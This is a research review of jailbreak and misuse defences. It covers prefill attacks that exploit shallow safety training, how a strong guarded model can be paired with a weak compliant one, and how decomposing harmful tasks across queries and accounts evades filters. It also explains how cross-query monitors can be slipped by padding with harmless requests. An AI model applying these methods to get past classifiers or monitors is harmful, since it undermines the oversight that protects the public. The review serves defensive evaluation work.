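Resampling is slow when the model rarely begins to comply. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and continues it half the time. An attacker who can only resample needs about 20,000 attempts on average, but one who can control how the reply begins skips the unlikely step and needs about two.

The gap is this wide only if the model, once started, tends to continue. The usual explanation comes from a 2024 paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, where the model learns to begin with an apology or a refusal. After those tokens, the model mostly continues the text in the same manner, so a reply that opens with compliance is already past the point where the model has learned to refuse.

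Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, looked inside four models with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate numbers into the words those numbers make more likely. One score measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and another measured how strongly it leaned towards words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". For each score, zero is the average for harmless requests.

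Harmful requests typically had high refusal and harmfulness scores just before the reply began. Both scores fell at different speeds as the model read the prefill. By the end of the prefill, the refusal score had fallen to the level of a harmless request, while the harmfulness score was still above that level and stayed detectable as the model continued writing. The refusal score recovered more strongly during the continuation in attacks that failed.

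So a model can still represent a request as harmful after it has lost the tendency to refuse it. This helps with halting, because a streaming classifier that reads the model's internal states, such as SingProbe or PGuard, can work on a model that wouldn't refuse, as long as those states contain a usable trace of harmfulness. That trace seems to remain after a prefill.

To test whether the lost tendency to refuse causes the harmful continuation, Yang and colleagues restored it artificially and compared the effect with changes of the same kind in random directions. On three models, between 34.5% and 80.5% of attacks still succeeded after random changes, compared with at most 11.5% after refusal was restored. On the fourth, Gemma 4 E4B, random changes cut the success rate to 0.3%, almost as low as restoring refusal did. These results support the causal explanation well for three models, but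 on Gemma any sufficiently large disturbance appears to stop the attack.

### Training models to recover from a short opening

Qi and colleagues' remedy was recovery training, which trains the model on examples where a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer are followed by a refusal. Later researchers have used this both as a component of new defences and as a baseline to improve on.

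The side effects of recovery training vary a lot between models. When Coalson and Hong gave it to Llama3-8B, the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered fell from 98% to 26%. Gemma2-9B still answered all of them after the training, but the average success rate of six jailbreaks that work through the wording of the request fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

Many models rely on a single internal pattern to refuse. In fail-closed training, Coalson and Hong find that pattern, block it, and retrain the model until it refuses without the pattern. They then find the new pattern, block both, and retrain again, continuing for ten rounds. The finished model should still refuse when an attack suppresses one or two of the patterns.

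The method was designed to defend against jailbreaks in the request, but it was also tested on prefills. This test used 200 harmful requests and five models, with the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of a compliant sentence placed at the start of the reply. The attack's average success rate fell from 49.6% without the training to 21.7% with it. Three of the models, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, stayed at or below 5.5% at every prefill length.

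Llama3-8B remained at 83.5% to 87.5% after the training and accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points in the average. Jailbreaks in the request succeeded against the same trained model only 0.5% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the five models. A provider who tested only those jailbreaks would have missed the weakness to prefills. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need training aimed explicitly at prefills.

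*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes Qi and colleagues' recovery training, though its main target is an attack that edits an open-weight model's parameters to remove its refusals. The attacker locates refusal by comparing the model's average internal state on harmful and harmless requests. INSEP trains the model so that its internal states for the two kinds of request overlap along the line between those averages, which leaves the attacker little to locate. Other parts of the training preserve the model's normal refusals and answers. The recovery training uses 86 different openings, and the later test used openings that were new to the model.

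Brugere and colleagues measured harm with a classifier that scores each response from 0 to 1, so their results aren't comparable with success rates. Under prefill attacks, the average score across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters was 0.339 without a defence and 0.036 with INSEP. A rival defence called LAT reached 0.003, but one of the models using it refused 86% of the harmless requests, so a low harm score isn't enough evidence that a defence works.

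The recovery training accounts for part of the result. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score under prefill was 0.101 with no defence, 0.062 with INSEP without the recovery training, and 0.022 with the full method. Removing the recovery training also made the model more vulnerable to most of the attacks that edit its parameters, so learning to refuse after a bad start seems to strengthen refusal more generally.

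These defences help most when the provider runs the model, because someone who has downloaded the parameters can train them further. In Brugere and colleagues' test on Llama-3.2-1B, a hundred steps of harmful training raised the harm score to 0.717 with INSEP, compared with 0.727 with no defence. Recovery training on a guarded service also cannot prevent a user from taking a truncated answer to an open-weight model.

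### Long prefills taken from a real answer

Unlike a compliant sentence of 25 tokens, a truncated output usually contains part of the answer, and it may be several times as long. Of the three new defences, only J-Anchor was tested with truncated outputs as prefills.

For each of 572 harmful requests, Yang and colleagues had a separate model with its refusals removed write a full answer. They placed the first 500 tokens of that answer at the start of the guarded model's reply and let the guarded model write up to 512 more. They counted an attack as successful only if the new text was harmful. For comparison, they also tested a short fixed opening.

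J-Anchor works while the model is running and needs no retraining. Just before the reply begins, it records the refusal and harmfulness scores and multiplies the higher one by a constant, usually 3, to set a target. If the refusal score is 1.5 and the harmfulness score is 2, the target is 6. As the model reads the prefill, J-Anchor raises the refusal score to the target whenever it is below, and it intervenes again during the continuation if the score drops below its original value. It does nothing if both scores were low at the start, so harmless requests mostly go through unchanged.

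The table also includes Any-Depth Alignment, an earlier defence that pauses the response every 25 tokens and puts the model back in the position it is in at the start of a reply. In the version shown here, a separate detector reads the model's internal numbers at each pause and stops the response if they indicate harm, which makes this version a streaming classifier. The figures are success rates on the largest of the three sets, which has 313 requests.

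| Model | Short opening, no defence | 500 tokens, no defence | 500 tokens, J-Anchor | 500 tokens, Any-Depth Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 90.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 91.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% | 90.7% | 11.5% | 0.0% |

Without a prefill, these models gave a harmful answer to at most 1.9% of the same requests. Long prefills worked better than the short opening on every model, so results for short openings probably understate what a user can do with a long truncated answer. Both defences stopped most of the attacks, but each did worse on one model. J-Anchor was clearly less effective on Qwen3-8B than on the other three models, though a second judge put the attack success rate there at 4.5% instead of 11.5%.

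The last column is especially relevant to halting because it shows that a separate detector, given a long piece of a harmful answer, usually cut off what came next. This is consistent with the finding that the trace of harmfulness lasts longer than the tendency to refuse.

Yang and colleagues claim that J-Anchor refuses fewer harmless requests than Any-Depth Alignment on most models. With their main judge, this is true by a wide margin. On Qwen3.5-4B, for example, J-Anchor refused 6.4% of one set of harmless requests and Any-Depth Alignment refused 40.8%. With the second judge, the figures were 6.8% and 4.8%, and Any-Depth Alignment refused slightly fewer requests on all four models. The judges may count answers that stop partway differently, which Any-Depth Alignment produces but J-Anchor doesn't. J-Anchor's advantage in mathematics looks more reliable. On the same model, it solved 90 of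 100 hard problems and Any-Depth Alignment solved 80, compared with 92 for the model without a defence.

### How close these tests come to a halted response

Even the 500-token prefills differ from the text a user keeps when a streaming classifier stops a response. They are roughly 375 words long, about five times the average that Li and colleagues' detector lets through. They are also cut at a fixed length, so many will already include openly harmful material, whereas a streaming classifier is meant to stop the response before such material appears or just after. A typical truncated answer should therefore help the attacker less than these prefills did, though one cut unusually late might help about as much.

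The evidence on long prefills is also limited. It comes from one paper that tested four small models, and the prefilled text came from a model that would have written the whole answer anyway. The results show that a guarded model can be made to continue another model's harmful text, and how often defences prevent this, but not how much a user gains by feeding a service's truncated answer back to it while the classifier that cut it off is still running.

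The outcome of that attempt would depend partly on which tokens the halting rule counts. Li and colleagues' detector stops at the fourth harmful token. If a service applies this rule to the prefill and the continuation together, a returned fragment with three harmful tokens causes the response to stop at the next one. If it counts only newly written tokens, every round can reveal three more harmful ones. A service that accepts prefills should therefore score them as part of the response. It can also stop accepting them, which removes this route.

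A user who can't set the opening of the reply can still paste the fragment into an ordinary message and ask for the rest. The success rates above don't apply to that case, because the model starts its own reply from the beginning, where safety training has the most effect. The fragment is only quoted material in the request, and it may make the harmful purpose easier to recognise.

### Whether the continuation completes the answer

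None of these experiments checked whether the prefill and the continuation together formed a complete and correct answer. Many continuations of 512 new tokens would have stopped before the answer was complete, since the original answers could run to 8,192 tokens. The main judge in the J-Anchor tests was also told to accept code that contains errors. A 90% success rate therefore means that the model kept writing harmful text in 90% of cases, but the share of usable answers could be much lower.

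Completeness is easier to check when the missing text already exists. If a model has memorised a book, a researcher can give it the opening of a chapter and compare its continuation with the printed text word by word. The researcher can then calculate the share recovered by counting matching words, without needing a judge.

But a memorised book is an unusually favourable case for prefix continuation. The model has learned one particular sequence of words, and a passage from the book helps it continue from the right point. Each correct sentence makes the next one more likely to be correct, and separate attempts can be joined because they all reproduce the same text. When a model composes harmful instructions afresh, there is no original text to make separate attempts fit together or to check them against. Even near-complete recovery of a book would therefore be weak evidence that a user can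 recover the missing half of a new set of instructions.

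## Experiments on finishing the answer with a second model

A user who can't get the rest of an answer from the guarded model can give the truncated answer to a second model to finish. Some providers pass halted requests to a weaker model of their own, but here the user chooses the second model. If that model runs on the user's own computer, the provider can't check its output with a classifier or cut off access by closing an account.

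Safety tests usually give a single model a dangerous task and record whether it succeeds. A strong guarded model fails the task because it refuses or a classifier stops it, and a weak model fails because its answer is wrong, so both pass the safety test. However, a person with access to both can combine the capability of one with the willingness of the other, and testing each model separately does not measure what the pair can do.

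### What pairs of models achieved

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) is the founding study of this approach. Its attacker has a set of models and a limited number of turns. At each turn, the attacker looks at all the earlier outputs, picks a model and sends it a request. The attacker wins if any output passes a fixed test, for example that a malicious program runs. With only one model, this is the ordinary safety test. The threat model covers attackers who can't do the task themselves or who want to automate it, since others would gain nothing from the models.

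In the 2025 conference version, Jones and colleagues add a definition that calls a model safe for a task if it can't complete the task by itself. They reject defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful output, because that would make a spell-checker unsafe and a powerful model safe however much it helped a weaker one.

In the experiments, the strong model did the part of each task that was hard but harmless, and the weak model did the part that was easy but harmful. There were four kinds of task:

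- 300 programming problems in which the code had to contain a deliberate security flaw
- 300 explicit images
- 130 hacking scripts
- tweets meant to lower a user's opinion of a politician

The strong models were three versions of Claude 3 and, for images, DALL-E 3. For comparison, Jones and colleagues ran each model alone, once with a single request and once with the task divided into two parts that the same model completed. The table shows the better of those two results and the highest combined score with any strong model.

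| Task | Weak model | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B | 2.3% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Images, ordinary activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4% | 0% | 14% |
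| Images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Images, yoga on a beach | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12% | 1% | 54% |

The pair did better in every row. Dividing the task doesn't explain the improvement, because Mistral 7B's score on the programming problems fell from 24.3% to 17.0% when it did both parts. The models also failed for the expected reasons. On the hacking scripts, the two larger Claude models refused at least 96% of the time, while the two weak models answered 99% of the time but were usually wrong.

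Some of the gains are much less certain than others. Mixtral's 6-point gain on flawed code is only about 1.6 standard errors, and with Claude 3 Haiku as its partner, Mixtral scored 24.3%, slightly less than it did alone. Jones and colleagues write that no model except Mixtral reaches 4% alone on the hacking scripts, but their results include 10.8% for Haiku when it did both parts. With Claude 3 Opus as its partner, Haiku scored only slightly higher, at 13.1%.

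GPT-4 judged the code and scripts, and some of the authors admit they struggled to judge correctness without a model's help. The image results are more reliable because the authors labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one. The tweet results are the least reliable because GPT-4 simulated all the users, and nobody knows whether real people would have reacted the same way. In those simulations, the gain from combining models grew from 5% for one target user to 33% for two at once.

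In these experiments, the strong model gave complete answers to harmless requests, so a streaming classifier would have had nothing to stop. The weak model then had to add something easy to finished work, whereas a model completing a halted answer may have to supply the hardest step. The 42.7% for Llama 2 70B therefore can't be used to estimate how often a finishing model completes a truncated answer.

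The provider is in a similar position in both cases, though. Jones and colleagues point out that it sees only the requests sent to its own model, not what the weak model does with the answers. They suggest that websites could filter the results instead, for example by scanning shared code for planted flaws. Such filtering would be expensive, require many sites to take part, and miss anything the attacker never uploads.

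### Newer models

The 2025 version has the same models and scores as the 2024 one, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with the leading models of 2026. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for attacks spread over many queries, pairs a strong guarded model with a weak one from the somewhat newer Qwen2.5 family that complies with harmful requests. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning open-weight models on a guarded model's permitted outputs closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between them and an unrestricted frontier model.

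An uncensored model may also need less help than its size suggests. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) scored how much practical help models gave with fraud. An uncensored model with 8 billion parameters scored above most of the safety-trained models, and larger or newer models showed no clear advantage. On tasks like these, an attacker who pairs such a model with a safety-trained one may get a high score that the small model could have reached alone.

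### The three scores a claim needs

The earlier example, in which truncated answers raised a finishing model from 30 correct answers to 34, did not include how many questions the strong model could have answered with its safeguards off. If that number is 35, the attacker now has almost everything the safeguards were protecting, but if it is 95, the attacker has very little of it.

An experiment therefore has to score three setups on the same questions: the finishing model alone, the finishing model with the truncated answers, and the strong model without its safeguards. The scores below are invented and are the number of correct answers out of 100.

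| Finishing model | Alone | With truncated answers | Strong model unguarded | Gain from truncated answers | Still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 45 | 80 | 35 | 35 |
| Medium | 40 | 52 | 80 | 12 | 28 |
| Strong | 70 | 74 | 80 | 4 | 6 |

The last row has the highest raw score and the smallest gain. The first row's raw score is much lower, but its truncated answers revealed half of what the safeguards could have withheld.

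The percentage of the gap closed can also be misleading. In the last row, the truncated answers added only a third as many correct answers as in the middle row, but they closed more of the gap between the finishing model and the strong one (40% compared with 30%).

Jones and colleagues measured versions of the first two scores but not the third. Claude 3 Opus scored 0% on the flawed code because it refused, so that score doesn't measure how well it would have done without refusing. The 42.7% it reached with Llama 2 70B could be nearly all of its ability or less than half.

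### Unfinished reasoning on harmless problems

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring all three scores, although it uses only harmless problems. Three stronger models wrote out their reasoning on competition mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues cut each text into ten roughly equal parts and gave four weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on up to the whole text.

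When given the whole text, the weaker models nearly matched the stronger ones, with average differences of 0.2 percentage points in mathematics, 0.5 on the knowledge questions and 3.6 on the puzzles. The smallest model solved only 16% of the mathematics problems alone, compared with 70% to 84% for the stronger models, so a weak model can make use of a complete text that it usually couldn't have written itself.

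When the weaker model was given only part of the text, the result depended on whether it could continue reasoning or had to answer at once. In mathematics, models that had to answer at once mostly copied. In 94.5% of their eventual successes, they first answered correctly only when the text already stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first successes came before that point. On the puzzles, whose answers have many entries, models that had to answer at once first succeeded when the text contained 82.8% of the entries on average, compared with 37.7% for models that could continue reasoning.

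The 88.1% may include problems that the weaker model would have solved anyway. Cheng and colleagues therefore separately examined 494 mathematics cases in which the weaker model had failed alone but succeeded when given text that did not yet contain the answer. The text had mainly provided an approach to the problem in 235 cases and intermediate results in 234. A language model sorted the cases, and the researchers agreed with it on 42 of the 50 they checked. An approach can come early in an answer and look harmless, so cutting the answer off before any dangerous detail appears may still give a capable finishing model something useful. But these texts were a model's working notes, which may contain more clues than an answer written for a user.

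In *Broken Chains* (2026), models that had to answer from truncated reasoning did worse than models with no reasoning at all. The paper suggests that the truncated text introduces quantities or premises without resolving them, and the model then invents an ending that contradicts what came before. Code survived truncation better, perhaps because half a loop still shows that something repeats. When an output is halted partway, giving the truncated answer to a second model could therefore produce a worse result than giving it nothing, and the effect probably differs between a program and a set of written instructions.

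Both papers used an answer key, which an attacker doesn't have. Agreement between several finishing models is a poor substitute when the text is short. Cheng and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems by accepting the first answer that two weaker models agreed on. Accuracy was 27 points below the stronger model's if the weaker models had to answer at once, and 10 points below if they could continue. When four models had to agree twice in a row, accuracy came within about 1.5 points of the stronger model's, but the models needed 74% to 82% of the text on average. A streaming classifier that works as intended leaves the user with much less of the text.

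### As open-weight models catch up

The best models that anyone can run without supervision to finish a cut-off answer are open-weight, so the value of cutting an answer off depends on how far these models trail the guarded ones. Epoch AI, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, measured on an index that combines many tests of general ability. The gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The individual scores are fairly uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, but their uncertainty ranges overlap.

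A model's general ability may not predict its skill in any one dangerous area well. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on cyber tasks only and estimated that they were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On a long simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier even when new, so its lag on that test may well be longer than 4 to 7 months. Neither model's safeguards were much of an obstacle. AISI warns against applying these results to other capabilities,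 so they should not be used for chemistry or biology.

Later figures for cyber tasks show open-weight models slightly further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026), a running list of its findings, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. The lag may also be longer than it looks, since *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

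A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models improve quickly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, which had replaced GLM-5.2 as the top open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading US models.

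A better finishing model needs less of a truncated answer to complete the rest, so a stop early enough to defeat a weak model may come too late. But it also solves more of the tasks alone, which gives the attacker less reason to use the guarded model. In the invented table, the gain from the truncated answer falls from 35 to 4 as the finishing model's solo score rises from 10 to 70. For a task that open-weight models already do well, stopping the guarded model early protects little, even if the truncated answer is worthless.

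The truncated answer probably helps most when the finishing model is capable enough to use it but would struggle without it. The flawed-code results only partly fit this. Working with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 13B gained 4 points, Llama 2 70B gained 39, and Mixtral, which was already at 25% alone, gained 6. But Mistral 7B, which started at almost the same level as Mixtral, gained 25. Jones and colleagues expect the risk from combinations to grow as both weak and strong models improve. Their data support this for the total success rate but not for the guarded model's contribution to it.

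So halting can help most on tasks that only the newest guarded models can do, and for each task that benefit lasts until open-weight models catch up. Nobody knows whether the lag will stay this short. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in two closed models in April 2026, and it says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match them.

### Responses that a classifier really halted

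No published study appears to start from responses that a streaming classifier halted. Jones and colleagues used complete answers to harmless requests, and Cheng and colleagues cut harmless reasoning at fixed fractions of its length. *Reasoning Relay* (2025), which also passes unfinished mathematics to a second model, chose where to cut based on the first model's confidence in its own words. A streaming classifier cuts where it detects harm, which is likely to be close to the part the attacker wants, so results from other kinds of cut may not apply to responses it halts.

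Existing collections of harmful responses would suit such a study poorly because, according to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the report on a new streaming classifier, nearly every harmful response in typical collections is harmful from its first token. On one such collection, Yu and colleagues' detector caught 88.7% of unsafe responses within two sentences, compared with 71.5% for its strongest competitor. A finishing model given only a sentence or two will probably do about as well as it would without them. Long truncated answers, left by late stops, are the most likely to help, so a study would need answers that turn harmful late and would have to report late stops separately from early ones.

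An experiment would also have to separate the information in a truncated answer from its effect on the finishing model's willingness to answer. Prefills make many models less likely to refuse, so a truncated answer could raise the finishing model's score without giving it any useful information. Using a finishing model that never refuses would remove that effect. Experts would then have to check whether the completed answers work.

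Outside researchers can build much of this with an open-weight model and a published detector. They can't do it for a commercial service, because they have neither its halted responses nor access to its model with the safeguards off. The provider has the model and can record the responses, so it could measure all three scores.

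## Experiments on answers spread over many queries

In decomposition, every request may get a harmless answer, so a streaming classifier has nothing to halt. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this case from direct harm by the context a monitor needs. A monitor needs no context to recognise a single message that achieves a harmful aim, but it has to consider requests together when the harm is spread over many of them.

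Attackers can also combine pieces of responses that a classifier halted, but each stop leaves a record that the provider can count. Most experiments use complete pieces that nothing flagged, which leave no such record. They therefore measure what an attacker can get without triggering a stop, and provide little evidence about how useful several truncated answers are when combined.

### Leakage past two filters

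Glukhov and colleagues tested their theory of leakage on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They kept the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe. The same classifier checked all requests to the guarded model, Llama 3.1 70B, and all its answers, so asking one of these questions directly would have failed. The attacker, a smaller model, typically exchanged six messages with the guarded model per attempt.

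The experiment measured how confident each attacker was in the correct answer before and after each attempt, and used the change to calculate leakage. For comparison, the same attackers used PAIR, a standard jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it.

| Attacker's model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attempt, biology | Flags per attempt, chemistry |
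|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

The paper doesn't specify the unit of leakage, but going from a blind guess among four options to certainty is a leakage of 2 in bits, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, though the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be chance (p = 0.32).

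The flag counts matter more for halting. If a provider closed accounts at the fifth flag, an attacker using Mistral could make about two attempts at chemistry questions with PAIR and about 17 with decomposition. An attacker using Llama could make well over a hundred attempts at biology questions with decomposition. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that PAIR does worse because getting past the filters conflicts with its other aim, obtaining a clear answer to a question the filters exist to block. Decomposition can gain a little from every harmless answer.

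Multiple-choice questions are a weak substitute for the answers that worry providers. The attacker sees the correct answer among four options, and recognising it takes less knowledge than writing a working procedure. The rise in confidence was also measured in a small language model, and nobody checked whether a person would have learned as much from the same text.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (an earlier version, mentioned above, was titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*). They found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. Glukhov and colleagues' filter forbade their questions, but an attacker could have asked the same questions directly on a service without that filter.

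### Questions that guarded models refuse

To fix this, Brown and colleagues wrote a new benchmark. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones and kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and two weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the candidates met these conditions, which left 50 biology questions and a small cybersecurity set.

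Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that complies with harmful requests, then acted as the attacker. It could send up to twelve requests per question to a guarded model. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly, with the best of four jailbreaks for comparison.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
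| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Decomposition clearly beat the other methods against GPT-5 and o3, and narrowly beat them against GPT-4o. Brown and colleagues also claim that it did best against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one jailbreak scored marginally higher there. A jailbreak also did better against models that answered most questions anyway.

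GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates how much it helped the attacker, who could have used the small model, Qwen2.5-7B, alone. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 27.6% and 33.2% when it divided the questions and answered all the parts itself, so GPT-5's answers added roughly 17 to 23 points.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%, so a provider that counted refusals would have found many. This attack was weaker than the one the theory assumes, in which every piece passes.

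Brown and colleagues attribute the gain to the strong model's knowledge rather than to the extra computation used in answering several questions. As evidence, they applied the same procedure to ordinary WMDP questions, which the target was willing to answer. If splitting up a question helped by itself, accuracy should have risen there too, but it was lower than when the target was asked directly.

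By contrast, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) found that dividing a task can raise the success rate. On 12 tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 44.4% when it received the whole task, and 63.9% when a weaker model divided the task and adapted each request to the previous answers. The weaker model solved none alone. The success rate was only 27.8% when the division was fixed in advance, so how the task is divided seems to matter a lot. The gain over asking directly is only about two tasks. Still, division may help with long, multi-step tasks in a way that it can't with a multiple-choice question.

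Another problem with the benchmark, which Brown and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that two of the three models that set its answer key, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, are open-weight. An attacker able to run them would hardly need a guarded model. In a further test, the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Even alone, it answered more than Qwen2.5-7B did with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5. The small model is still useful as a stand-in for a person without expertise, and Brown and colleagues defend the choice on that basis, though they call the stand-in imperfect.

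### Tasks carried out by agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for agents, which are models that use tools to act on other systems, such as databases or file stores. The tasks take place in a simulated workplace, and nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. A language model divided each task into subtasks, six on average, and the agent received them one at a time. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation history after each subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a different account every time. Only the changes to files and databases carried over.

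DecompBench measures the combined outcome better than the text experiments do, because an answer that sounds harmful but doesn't work does not count as a success. Each task has checkpoints, such as whether a particular row now exists in a database, and all of them must pass for the task to succeed. About 75% of the checkpoints are fixed rules that need no judge. GPT-4o judged the rest, at least in part, and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 150.

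| | Whole task refused | Any subtask refused | Success, whole task | Success, divided task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | up to 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Most of the remaining failures were mistakes rather than refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded less often than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

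Filters on single requests would have helped little. Three safety classifiers, shown each subtask on its own, labelled about 97% of subtasks harmless. If the other 3% were spread evenly and independently, about 17% of six-part tasks would include a flagged subtask. Blocking that subtask might well stop the task, but the other 83% of tasks would go through. Filters may have more chances to catch real agent attacks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports that an agent working through a divided task typically does something harmful in itself, such as accessing credentials, several requests before the final one.

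DecompBench shows convincingly that dividing a task defeats refusals, but the benefit to an attacker is less certain. The researchers gave only the whole tasks to their baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed, and it completed none of them. However, two of the seven agents are open-weight. Qwen3-Coder-30B reached 32.0% on divided tasks, and the other six agents, including the much larger open-weight GLM-5.3, reached at least 42.7%. Anyone with the hardware can run either open-weight model without a provider that can halt its responses, so the guarded agents' advantage is considerably smaller than the increase from 2.8%.

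### Answers recombined from separate conversations

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* covers 600 harmful goals from several fields. A single model with its refusals removed turned each goal into five neutral questions and later combined the answers. Eight different models answered the questions. Only the answering model varied, so any difference between the final texts came from the answers.

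Four language models then compared the final texts in pairs and chose the text in each pair that would give more practical help with the harmful aim. A result counted only if at least three of the four agreed. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the larger models' answers tended to win, which fits the paper's theory that better models make combined answers riskier.

Comparing texts in pairs is easier than scoring each one, but it only ranks the models, so the winning text may still be useless in practice. The paper acknowledges that some judges agreed poorly with each other, and that experts would have to review the texts before anyone could draw conclusions about real capability. The main comparison also has no baseline for what the combining model could have written without any answers, so it doesn't measure how much the attacker gained from them.

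The study contains the closest evidence on pieces that a safeguard has cut short. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the questions outright and partly refused another 19.2%, the highest partial rate of the eight models, but its combined texts were still competitive with the others. DeepSeek refused 11.1% outright and did comparatively poorly. The paper concludes that partial refusals still provide enough content to be useful, while full refusals give the combining model little to use.

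That explanation is plausible but untested. GPT-5.2 answered 79% of the questions in full, and those answers may account for most of the result. Comparing the aims that had partial refusals with those that had none would help test the explanation. If partial refusals were independent of each other, about two thirds of the aims would have had at least one among their five answers, so there should be enough aims in both groups to compare. Partial refusals also omit selected parts of an answer, whereas a streaming classifier removes everything after a certain point.

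### How a cross-query monitor works

A cross-query monitor has to remember earlier requests, find those related to the new one and judge them together. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* illustrates the second step with someone building a robot, who asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in separate conversations. The questions share almost no vocabulary, so a monitor that looked for similar wording would not connect them.

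Brown and colleagues link requests by account. Their monitor works as follows:

1. A small classifier scores each new request for harm.
2. The monitor keeps the account's 30 highest-scoring requests, from any conversation and however old.
3. At each new request, a language model reads these 30, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is harmful, the service refuses that user's later requests.

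A simpler version that keeps only the most recent requests fails when an attacker sends enough harmless requests between the suspicious ones, because the suspicious ones drop out of its memory. Keeping the highest-scoring requests avoids this, as long as the pieces of the attack look at least slightly more suspicious than ordinary requests.

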